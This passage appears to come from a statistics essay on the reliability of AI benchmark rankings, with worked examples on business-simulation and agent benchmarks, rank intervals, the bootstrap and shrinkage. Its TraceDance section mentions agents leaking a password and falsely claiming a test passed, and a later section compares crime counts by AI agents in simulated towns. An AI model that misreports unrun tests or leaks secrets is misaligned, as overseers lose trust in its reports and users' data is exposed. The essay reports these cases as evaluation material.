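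Let B be the between-model variance, the variance of the model effects, and W the run-to-run variance, the variance of the run effects. If the two kinds of effect are independent, scores from single runs have a variance of B + W. The *reliability* of one run is the share that comes from lasting differences between models:

reliability of one run = B / (B + W)

Averaging k runs of each model leaves B unchanged and divides W by k:

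reliability of a k-run average = B / (B + W/k)

If r is the reliability of one run, this is the same as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reliability also predicts how well a second study would agree with the first. Suppose two teams each run every model once. A model's two scores share the model effect but have independent run effects, so the covariance between the teams' scores is B. Each team's scores have variance B + W, so the expected correlation between the two sets is B / (B + W), which is the reliability.

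This ratio is an intraclass correlation, like ρ in the design effect, but it measures how similar runs of the same model are, rather than agents in the same run. Agents in the same run may be highly correlated because they share luck. Separate runs don't share that luck, so a high correlation between runs of the same model is evidence of a lasting difference between models.

### Business Arena

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports enough repeat runs to do this calculation. The researchers, mostly at Alibaba, had 15 language models each run an online shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. Alibaba's Qwen models finished ninth and twelfth.

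The shop starts with $80,000 and trades for 30 simulated days. The model uses a set of more than 60 tools to pick products, order stock, set prices, advertise, answer customers and apply for permits. Overheads are $200 a day, so a shop that does nothing loses money, and selling without a required permit brings fines that rise for repeat violations. The score is the shop's final net worth, which counts cash in full, money still due from sales at 97% and unsold stock at 85% of its cost, and subtracts debts.

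The shop competes with sixty other sellers, all of them programs that follow written rules. One type's target price is 95% of its competitors' median. Pan and colleagues ran each model ten times and used the same world seed for all 150 runs, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a different market.

| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that kept the $80,000 (of 10) |
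|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 10 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | $28,321 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | $42,644 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | $31,759 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | $50,974 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $30,921 | 1 |
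| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,568 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $31,145 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $35,218 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 0 |

Averaging the squares of the table's 15 standard deviations gives an estimate of W, about 1.51 billion. Its square root, $38,800, is the typical distance of a run from its model's average. The variance of the 15 means is about 2.68 billion, but some of this is luck, because each mean comes from only ten runs. Subtracting W/10, or 0.15 billion, leaves an estimate of about 2.53 billion for B, or a standard deviation of about $50,300 between models.

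The reliability of one run is then 2.53 / (2.53 + 1.51) = 0.626, the same value Pan and colleagues report. Luck accounts for about 37% of the variation in a table based on one run per model. Averaging three runs raises the reliability to 0.83, averaging five raises it to 0.893, and averaging ten raises it to 0.944. In the published table, luck accounts for about 6% of the variation.

These figures use a single W for all the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's standard deviation is about 3.5 times GPT-5.5's. Gemini had the highest mean even though one of its runs lost money, while GPT-5.5 made a smaller but steadier profit. A single run therefore gives a much more precise estimate of GPT-5.5's average than of Gemini's.

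### Splitting the runs in half

Pan and colleagues also tested the ranking without the variance-components model. They randomly split each model's ten runs into two groups of five, ranked the 15 models separately in each half, and compared the two rankings. Over 50,000 such splits, the average rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. This is very close to the reliability of 0.893 that the variance-components model gives for five runs. The same three models came top in both halves in 98.7% of the splits.

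The order within the top three is much less certain. Pan and colleagues recorded whether both halves had the same leader but don't report how often this happened. The two halves always average to the ten-run means, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the highest mean, can lead both. If results roughly follow a bell curve, the published means and standard deviations imply that it led both in slightly less than 50% of the splits.

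The test is limited because both halves come from the same ten runs. If luck widened the gap between the third and fourth models in those runs, most splits would contain the inflated gap. A fresh set of runs could then agree with the table less often than the two halves agree with each other.

Neighboring models can be hard to tell apart even when the whole table has a high reliability, because the very strong and very weak models produce most of B. For just the six models from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Qwen 3.8 Max, the same calculation gives a reliability of only 0.43, even with ten runs each. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because choosing models for their similar results makes them look more alike than they are. Even so, a developer choosing between two of these six would be wrong to rely on the whole table's 0.944.

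### Simulations with many AI agents

Business Arena has only one AI agent in each run, so it is a stand-in for simulated towns, where every inhabitant is an AI. We can't assume its reliability carries over to them, because even for single agents the amount of luck depends heavily on the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of 432 configurations on each of four scientific tasks. The agent finished in only some of the five runs in 18% of the configurations on a set of astronomy questions, and in 72% on a task about RNA structure.

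A town of AI agents could rank models more or less reliably than the shop. Agents that react to each other may magnify small differences, which would increase W. But if the models behave as differently as the crime totals suggest, B is also large.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compares 12 downloadable models in short games played by groups of AI agents, running most of the models 30 times per game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents decide ten times whether to cooperate. Each earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The reliability of a single run, estimated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.91. In another game, four agents decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and the reliability for their final payments is about 0.97.

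So one run is nearly enough to reproduce the overall pattern in these games. But the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on two models that almost never cooperated. Without them, the reliability of one run falls to about 0.38. Five of the other models cooperated every time in every run, so more runs of the same game would be unlikely to separate them. The games also last only ten rounds and offer few choices, so their runs can differ much less than runs of a simulation that spans 15 days in a town with 120 tools.

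Longer or more open-ended simulations usually have few runs or use only one model. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated online forum over 30 days, but compares them with a real forum, not with other models. Hyland-Wood and colleagues published all 95 runs of their rebuilt town, with three to five main runs per condition, but every agent ran on the same Grok model.

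Studies that compare models tend to stop at about five runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) covers five model families with up to six runs each, and its estimates of the variation between runs became more precise with every added run. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a resource they can use up. The researchers ran each model five times per condition and call the results for individual models descriptive. *The Energy Society* (2026), another survival simulation with five runs per setting, warns that many of its values varied widely between runs and that small differences should be interpreted cautiously.

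None of these studies gives the reliability of a town like Emergence World, but we can use its published totals to calculate roughly how much reliability depends on the variation between runs. The four single-model worlds had 0, 2, 183 and 683 crimes, and the variance of these totals, about 104,000, estimates B + W. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 115 crimes, as in the invented Gemini runs used earlier. Then W is about 13,000, and the reliability of one run is 0.87. If the standard deviation is 246 crimes, as in the invented town that sometimes collapses and sometimes survives, W is about 60,500 and the reliability falls to 0.42. Four worlds are too few for a good estimate of B + W, and a model that never commits crimes surely varies less than the others.

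## How uncertain is a model's place in the table?

Business Arena's reliability of 0.944 describes its table as a whole. It doesn't show how certain Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place is, or whether GPT-5.5, in fifth, might really be fourth or seventh. A *rank interval* is the range of positions that are plausible for a model given the data. An interval of 1 to 3 means that the model could be first, second or third if we ranked all the models by their true averages.

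### Surgeons and fertility clinics

Statisticians developed rank intervals because newspapers kept publishing public-service statistics as league tables. In 1996, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter wrote that there had been no straightforward way to put an interval around a rank. They said faster computers now made this straightforward, because statisticians could simulate many plausible versions of the table and see how much each institution's rank changed.

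One of Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's examples came from New York State, which published the death rates of named heart surgeons' patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Of the 17 surgeons they examined, they could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half. Critics of the state's figures had pointed out that 46% of surgeons switched halves within a year, and blamed the adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when people with broadly similar results are ranked.

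Two years later, Marshall and Spiegelhalter's *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* applied the idea to 52 British clinics that had given 25,730 treatments in a year. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the live birth rate per treatment ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%. Chance alone can't explain such differences, because the confidence intervals of 18 clinics excluded the national average and chance would account for only two or three of those. Yet the researchers could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter of the table and five in the top quarter.

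The clinic in the bottom quarter was King's College Hospital, with a success rate of 8.6% from 1,453 treatments. Withington Hospital had a lower rate, 4.9%, but from only 147 treatments, so its true position was less certain. Southmead General Hospital ranked sixth from the top, but its 82 treatments were too few to place it confidently even in the top half.

Even clinics with many treatments had uncertain ranks in the middle of the table, where many clinics had similar success rates. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, was 25th from the bottom, and its rank interval ran from 15th to 36th. Small changes in success rate could also move a clinic many places. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places in a year, although the drop in its success rate was small enough to be chance.

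### How the simulation works

Marshall and Spiegelhalter explain their method with three imaginary clinics. For each clinic, they draw a bell curve centered on the observed success rate, with a width set by the confidence interval. Clinic A's curve has a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The curve's height at a given rate shows how plausible that rate is as the clinic's true success rate.

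A computer then picks one value at random from each curve and ranks the three. In the first round, it picked 4.69% for A, 6.36% for B and 7.85% for C, so A ranked lowest and C highest. In the second round, B ranked highest and C was in the middle. The researchers ran 10,000 rounds and counted how often each clinic took each position. The table includes shares they did not report, which are calculated by subtraction.

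| Clinic | Success rate (95% interval) | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% (3% to 5%) | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| B | 5% (3% to 7%) | 24% | 55% | 21% |
| C | 6% (3% to 10%) | 2% | 28% | 70% |

Clinic A has the worst record of the three but still has a 9% chance of being the best. Clinic B ranks second in the observed table, but there is almost a 50% chance that its true rank is first or last.

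A full table of this kind would be unreadable with 52 clinics, so the researchers sorted each clinic's 10,000 simulated ranks and reported the 250th and the 9,750th. These two ranks are the ends of the clinic's 95% rank interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the simulated ranks on either side.

### Is Gemini 3.1 Pro really first?

The same method works for Business Arena, using a model's mean over ten runs instead of a clinic's success rate. Each curve's standard deviation is the standard error of that mean, which is about $21,100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $14,900 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $10,800 for Fable 5.

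For two models, a formula can replace the simulation. If both curves are normal (bell-shaped), the probability that the model with the higher mean also has the higher true average is

Φ(gap between the means / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Gemini's mean is $19,621 above GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the square root is about $25,800. The ratio is 0.76, which gives a probability of 0.78. Against Fable 5, the gap is $24,284 and the square root about $23,700, which gives 0.85.

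These probabilities compare the models' true averages. Single runs are much less predictable. One Gemini run would beat one GPT-5.6 Sol run only about 60% of the time.

The probability that Gemini is truly better than both rivals is about 73%, compared with about 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9% for Fable 5 (figures are rounded). Gemini is therefore the best guess for first place, but there is more than a one-in-four chance that the table has the wrong leader. The 73% is higher than the 66% obtained by multiplying Gemini's probabilities of beating each rival, 0.78 and 0.85, because the two comparisons share the same ten Gemini runs and so are not independent. If those runs were unlucky, for example, Gemini's true average is higher than it looks in both comparisons.

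The top three models each have a rank interval of 1 to 3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in fourth place, has an interval of 4 to 6. These intervals should be somewhat wider, because the calculation assumes the standard errors are exact when they are only estimates from ten runs.

### Choosing between two models

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Pan and colleagues publish a 95% interval for every mean. The interval for Gemini 3.5 Flash, in fourth place, runs from $105,692 to $146,212. It overlaps with the intervals of all three models above it, which start at $140,816 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), $135,113 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and $139,781 (Fable 5). A reader could easily conclude that the data don't separate fourth place from the top three.

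That conclusion would be wrong for any one of these pairs. A 95% interval shows where one model's average is likely to lie. The two averages would usually be equal only if the better model's were near the bottom of its interval and the worse model's near the top, and both are unlikely to happen together. The correct test compares the gap between the averages with the standard error of that gap, which is the square root in the formula above.

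| Compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $62,536 | $22,900 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $42,915 | $17,400 | 2.47 |
| Fable 5 | $38,252 | $14,000 | 2.73 |

A test of a single pair at the usual 5% level requires a ratio of at least 1.96, or about 2.1 to 2.2 after allowing for the small number of runs, and all three pass.

In *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, Goldstein and Healy (1995) proposed drawing narrower intervals so that readers could compare means by eye. The width is chosen so that, on average over all pairs, a lack of overlap corresponds to a significant difference. When two means have the same standard error SE, their difference is just significant at 1.96 × √2 × SE. Two intervals that extend m × SE to either side just touch when the difference is 2 × m × SE. Setting these equal gives m = 1.96/√2,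 or about 1.39, and an interval of that width covers 83.4% of a normal curve. *Independent t-tests and the 83% confidence interval* (2014) recommends the 83.4% interval for this reason.

At this width, the same data give Gemini 3.5 Flash an interval that ends at about $138,400, so it no longer overlaps the intervals of the top three, which start at $148,200 or higher.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used intervals of this type for the exam results of English schools and colleges. Even after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades, they could not distinguish between the two institutions in about two thirds of all possible pairs from a sample of 75. They considered such intervals suitable for parents choosing between two or three local schools. A developer who had narrowed the choice to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash before looking at the results would be in the same position.

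### Comparing every model with every other

Scanning the whole table for a winner involves many more comparisons, because fifteen models form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If the models were all equally good, tests at the 5% level would still show a significant difference in about five of those pairs. The most striking gap, which a journalist might pick out, would probably be one of these false positives.

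*Tukey's method* allows for this by working out how large the largest gap is likely to be when all the models are equally good and their means differ only by luck. With fifteen such models, the largest ratio of gap to standard error among the 105 pairs stays below about 3.4 in 95% of repetitions, so only larger ratios count as evidence of a difference. The ratios of 2.47 and 2.73 in the table above are well below that threshold. Among fifteen equally good models, at least one pair would have a ratio of 2.73 or more about 29% of the time.

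Each of the top three models differs significantly from the fourth in a test of a single pair chosen in advance, but not when we use Tukey's method to correct for comparing all 105 pairs. Across the whole table, the single-pair test finds significant differences in 78 pairs, and Tukey's method finds them in about 48.

The result also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Textbook versions of Tukey's method pool the spread of all the models into one figure. For Business Arena, that would give every gap a standard error of about $17,400 and raise the ratio between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6, just above the cut-off. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's results vary more than any other model's in the table, so pooling understates their spread. Using each model's own standard deviation avoids this.

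Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, adapted Tukey's method to calculate rank intervals. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models that score significantly higher. Its worst possible place is the total number of models minus the number that score significantly lower. For example, if A scores significantly below B and C, and B and C don't differ significantly, A must be third and the other two could each be first or second. The intervals are *simultaneous*, meaning that all of them are correct together with 95% probability. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation doesn't guarantee this, because it treats each clinic separately.

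| Model | Rank interval, each model by itself | Simultaneous rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Fable 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 to 6 | 1 to 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 to 7 | 2 to 9 |

The two columns differ widely, and neither is entirely right. The simulation treats the observed means as the true averages, even though chance has already spread them apart, so its intervals tend to be too narrow when the true averages are close. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested a later version that other researchers had designed to give simultaneous intervals. They set the typical difference between true averages at half the size of the noise and aimed for 90% confidence. All the intervals were correct at once in only 47% of trials with ten institutions, and in about 3% with 30.

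Tukey's method, by contrast, protects against the case in which all the averages are equal, so its intervals are wider than necessary when they aren't. In the same trials, the intervals were all correct more than 99% of the time. Al Mohamad and colleagues therefore suggest a lower cut-off for tables in which exact ties are implausible. For fifteen models, interpolating between their published values gives a cut-off of about 2.9. The top three would still not be separated from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but two of them would come close. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) develops a different test, which can give narrower intervals when scores are close together but requires much more computation.

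I think the three leading models are probably the best three in this market. The evidence supports that as a tentative conclusion, but it is a little too weak for a headline finding that someone chose after seeing the results.

### Why three to five runs are too few to resample

Many researchers calculate intervals with the *bootstrap*, which doesn't assume a bell curve. A computer draws a new set of runs from the observed ones, with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the means and ranks, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

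With three runs per model, the 95% interval for the mean always spans the range from the lowest run to the highest. This is because one resample in 27 consists of the lowest run three times over and another one in 27 of the highest, and both shares exceed 2.5%. If the results are symmetric around the true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. With five runs and bell-shaped results, it contains the true mean roughly 85% of the time.

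Ranks can look more certain than they should. If all three of one model's runs beat all three of another's, every resample will put the models in the same order, so the bootstrap probability that the first model ranks higher will be 100%. Two identical models produce this pattern in 10% of cases. In a table of fifteen identical models with three runs each, we would expect about ten of the 105 pairs to show it. With five runs each, the chance for each pair falls to 0.8%.

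A model's rank is even less certain when some of its runs collapse. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another test in which language models run a business, reports five runs for each model. GPT-5.5 finished with ¥702,000 on average, and its standard deviation was ¥616,000 because two of its five runs went bankrupt. If those two ended near zero, the other three must have averaged about ¥1.17 million. Resampling these runs mostly varies how many bankrupt ones are drawn, and it treats 40% as the true bankruptcy rate. But two bankruptcies in five runs are compatible with any rate from about 5% to 85%. GPT-5.5's true average could therefore be near the top of the table or near the bottom, and resampling the same five runs can't determine which.

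The bootstrap also can't produce an event that didn't occur in the original runs. A model with no bankruptcies in five runs will have none in any resample, however fragile its business is.

More runs give the bootstrap enough values to draw from, but they don't correct its overconfidence about near ties. Al Mohamad and colleagues note that the bootstrap is the most common way to build rank intervals and that other statisticians have criticized it for this failure. With three to five runs, it is better to use the ordinary formula with the larger multiplier that small samples require (4.30 standard errors for three runs, 2.78 for five) and to print every run so that readers can see any clusters.

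### Rank intervals in recent agent benchmarks

A few AI researchers have begun to publish this kind of uncertainty. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records of mistakes by real agents, such as leaking a password or claiming that a test had passed when nobody had run it. They gave nine language models the situation just before each mistake and graded what each model did next. The test cases, more than 4,000 in total, form 107 small benchmarks, one for each type of request.

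The researchers resampled the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times to obtain rank intervals. The bootstrap is more reliable here because it draws from 107 units instead of three or five.

| Models | Pass rates | 95% rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2% to 29.3% | Within 2 to 5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9% to 23.5% | 6 to 9 |

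The nine models in the table fall into three groups. Min and colleagues found no significant differences between neighboring models within a group, so this evidence doesn't justify choosing the sixth model over the ninth.

The border between the lower two groups is less secure than the confidence intervals suggest, because the intervals don't allow for comparing all 36 pairs of models. GPT-5.6-Sol, in fifth place, leads Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, in sixth, by 3.7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.4. That gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, below Tukey's cut-off of about 3.1 for nine models, so the border is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 remains the clear winner, since its lead over second place is about 3.4 times its standard error.

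*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested pairs of models but did not calculate rank intervals. Its agents buy experiments on simulated scientific systems and write a model of the hidden mechanism. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven agents solved between 17 and 24 each.

All the agents worked on the same systems, so the researchers could compare each pair on the systems that only one of the two had solved. GPT 6 Astra solved 12 that Claude did not, and Claude solved 2 that GPT did not (p = 0.013). If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. Claude solved 16 that the third-placed agent, Muse Spark 1.3, did not, and Muse Spark solved 2 that Claude did not (p = 0.001). No pair among the remaining seven agents differed significantly.

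These tests don't correct for the number of pairs compared. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, 36, which gives 0.0014. Claude's lead over Muse narrowly passes this stricter threshold, but GPT's lead over Claude doesn't. GPT and Claude are therefore ahead of a group that can't be ranked, but the order between the two isn't settled.

Ji and colleagues also repeated some of the runs, which gives a rough check on the lower places. Over three complete attempts, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 systems, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 17, 16 and 15. Totals over 80 separate systems are fairly steady, but a difference of one or two systems is enough to reorder agents this close together.

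Both benchmarks test agents that work alone on many short tasks, so rank intervals for simulated towns will usually be much wider for the same amount of computing.

### What a table with wide intervals can still do

Intervals as wide as "1 to 6" still rule out a lot. At Tukey's cut-off, each of the top three models in Business Arena scores significantly higher than every model from seventh place down, so someone who needs a model to run a shop well can ignore more than half of the table. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 score significantly higher than the bottom six.

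Simultaneous intervals also identify the *set of possible leaders*, which is every model whose interval starts at 1. Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by the type of surgery they used for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. With 90% confidence, only seven of them could be first. When the researchers ranked the same hospitals by death rate, the intervals covered practically the whole table, and a separate test found no sign of real differences. The intervals showed that the ranking by death rate was worthless, which a plain list from 1 to 61 would have hidden.

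In Business Arena, the possible leaders are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 is excluded even though its mean is higher than Kimi K3's, because its ten runs were consistent enough to conclude that its average is below Fable 5's. Kimi K3 stays in the set because its runs varied too much to rule out a higher average, which is slightly odd. Excluding GPT-5.5 also depends on treating the standard errors as exact. A cut-off that allowed for ten runs would be close to 4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and would bring GPT-5.5 back, possibly along with Qwen 3.8 Max.

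A buyer can choose within the set on other grounds, such as price or the risk of a loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 didn't lose money in any run, so some buyers would sensibly prefer one of them to the top-ranked model.

*Tiers*, groups of models that the data can't put in order, are a convenient way to publish such results, but their borders can be misleading. The data can't separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, or Kimi K3 from Opus 4.8, yet Gemini is clearly better than Opus. Any line between tiers will divide some models that are indistinguishable. Printing each model's interval next to its score avoids the problem. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter suggested using rankings to screen for a few institutions at the extremes that need a closer look, and not as final judgements. Rankings of AI models are suited to the same use.

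For Emergence World, we can only use the standard deviations assumed earlier. If the crime count in each of the four single-model worlds had a standard deviation of 115 between runs, two models' single runs would have to differ by about 420 crimes for Tukey's method to rank one above the other. Gemini, with 683 crimes, would clearly be last, and the other three models could each take any of the first three places. With a standard deviation of 246, the required gap would be nearly 900 crimes, and any of the four models could take any place.

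However, assuming the same spread for every model may overstate the uncertainty in Claude's rank. If Claude's runs all end at or near zero crimes, as the researchers' remark about consistent character suggests, a few published runs of each model could be enough to rank Claude above Grok. GPT-5-mini would then be the only other serious contender for first place.

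## Does the top score overstate the top model?

Gemini 3.1 Pro finished its ten Business Arena runs with an average of $188,488, but its true average is probably lower. A model is more likely to top the table if its runs were lucky, so the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

### Picking the luckiest score

Suppose several equally good models run the shop, and each model's results follow a bell curve with the typical standard deviation between runs, $38,800. The table shows how far the highest score would lie above the true average.

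| Equally good models | Overstatement with one run each | With ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $21,900 | $6,900 |
| 5 | $45,100 | $14,300 |
| 15 | $67,400 | $21,300 |

Adding models increases the overstatement because each one is another chance of a lucky score. The overstatement should be smaller in Business Arena because the real models there differ a lot, and a model that is far ahead of the others can come first without luck.

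The lowest score tends to be too low for the same reason. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned that when a school or hospital near the bottom of a ranking seems to improve, the cause may simply be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The developer of a last-placed model can expect a somewhat better score next time even if it changes nothing.

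In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards for language models, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems and 173 entries. They studied the luck that comes from the choice of problems, since a different 500 would have suited different models. They drew 268 problems at random, with replacement, noted which entry came first, and subtracted its score on all 500 from its score on that draw. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to match the full set.

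The two tied leaders each solved 79.2% of the problems, and the researchers estimate that this score is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. When the researchers re-ranked the entries on each draw, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues also checked the correction on problems not used in the ranking. For each of 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half of the problems and scored them again on the other half. The winner's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points.

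Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of answers from each model, so their estimate leaves out random variation between runs. Their method also needs many problems to resample, and a simulated town with three to five runs per model has no comparable set. An older correction, which uses the scores of the other models in the table, can be used for such small studies.

### How shrinkage works

*Shrinkage* moves each score towards the group average:

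estimate = group mean + w × (score − group mean)

w = between-model variance / (between-model variance + run variance / k)

k is the number of runs averaged to get the score. If w is 1, the score doesn't change, and if w is 0, every model gets the group mean. When all models have the same run variance, w is the reliability of a k-run average, calculated earlier for Business Arena as a whole.

This is the right amount because w is the slope of the best straight line for predicting models' true averages from their scores. That slope is the covariance of the true averages and the scores, divided by the variance of the scores. The covariance equals the between-model variance, because luck in the runs is unrelated to a model's true average. The between-model variance is the numerator of w, and the variance of the scores is its denominator.

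In Business Arena, the group mean is about $94,300 and the between-model variance is about 2.53 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's run variance is 66,641², or 4.44 billion, which falls to 0.444 billion after averaging ten runs. Its w is therefore 2.53 / (2.53 + 0.444) = 0.85. Gemini's score is $94,200 above the group mean, so its estimate is 94,300 + 0.85 × 94,200, or about $174,400. The last two columns of the table show the results if each score had come from a single run.

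| Model | Score | w, ten runs | Estimate, ten runs | w, one run | Estimate, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 0.85 | $174,400 | 0.36 | $128,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 0.92 | $162,800 | 0.53 | $133,900 |
| Fable 5 | $164,204 | 0.96 | $161,100 | 0.68 | $142,100 |

With ten runs, the order stays the same, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol falls from about $19,600 to $11,600. With one run, the order of the three reverses. A single Gemini run of $188,488 would be weak evidence of a high average because Gemini's results vary so much. Fable 5 is more consistent, so a single high score from it would be stronger evidence. The formula gives less weight to a score that could easily have been different, but it doesn't penalize Gemini for being erratic.

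Shrinkage also narrows the gap between the highest and lowest means, which Pan and colleagues report as ninefold. The mean for last-place MiniMax M2.5 rises from $20,856 to about $23,100, and the ratio falls to about 7.6.

These results assume that runs are independent, that the fifteen models are a sample from one broad population, and that the group mean, the between-model variance and each model's run variance are known. Run variances can't be calculated from one run per model, so in a real study of that kind they would have to come from another source. If these scores came from single runs, their spread would also imply a smaller between-model variance, about 1.17 billion. Using that figure would shrink the scores further, and the order would still be reversed.

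The assumption about run variances matters most. If all models shared the average run variance, w would be 0.94 for each model after ten runs. Shrinkage would then never change the order, and Gemini's lead would still be about $18,500. Using a separate variance for each model is more realistic here, since Gemini's results vary far more than GPT-5.5's. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Gemini's could plausibly be from about $46,000 to $122,000, so the estimate of $174,400 for Gemini is less precise than it looks.

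If the models share the same run variance, shrinkage reduces the typical error of a single-run score from $38,800 to about $30,700. For a ten-run score, it reduces the error only from $12,300 to $11,900. So shrinkage helps most when there are few runs, as is usual in simulated towns.

### Better estimates, less certain ranks

Shrinkage moves the models' estimates closer together, so it tends to make their order less certain. Repeating the earlier simulation with the shrunken estimates lowers Gemini's chance of being the best of the top three from 73% to about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol's chance rises from 19% to 24%, and Fable 5's from 9% to 16%.

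Goldstein and Spiegelhalter found the same effect among New York's heart surgeons. After shrinkage, they could confidently place only two of the 17 surgeons in the upper or lower half of the table, down from five before it.

### Empirical Bayes and full hierarchical models

The calculation above uses *empirical Bayes*. A *prior* describes what we expect of a model before seeing its own results, and a *posterior* describes what we believe after combining the prior with those results. In empirical Bayes, we estimate the prior from the data, in this case the table itself. This gives a bell curve centered on $94,300, with a standard deviation of about $50,300.

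Estimating the prior and then treating it as exact makes the posteriors too narrow. Laird and Louis (1989) demonstrated this in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, using exam results from 18 British secondary schools. In one comparison, the leading school's rank averaged 1.5 across its plausible positions. Allowing for uncertainty in the prior changed that average to 2.7 and at least tripled the rank's standard deviation.

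A *full hierarchical model* includes that uncertainty by placing priors on the group mean, the between-model variance and the run variances. A computer then draws thousands of plausible combinations of these values and recalculates every model's average for each one. If the data are compatible with both a small and a large between-model variance, some draws shrink the scores heavily and others hardly at all. The resulting interval is usually wider and reflects the uncertainty better.

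AI researchers have started to use hierarchical models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, released software for this purpose, called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for tests with nested data, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to larger groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of data. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to changes in the available data. According to the same study, AI evaluations still rarely use these models.

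Other recent work uses the idea to save computing or to combine scarce results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools information across test questions to decide when a model has answered enough of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) examined whether language models help beginners with five biology tasks. It compared statistical models that treated the tasks separately with ones that pooled them, and chose a hierarchical model because it better predicted results left out of the calculation. Both studies pool questions or tasks, but shrinking the scores of competing AI models towards each other also requires assuming that those models belong to a common population.

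### Three ways to order the same models

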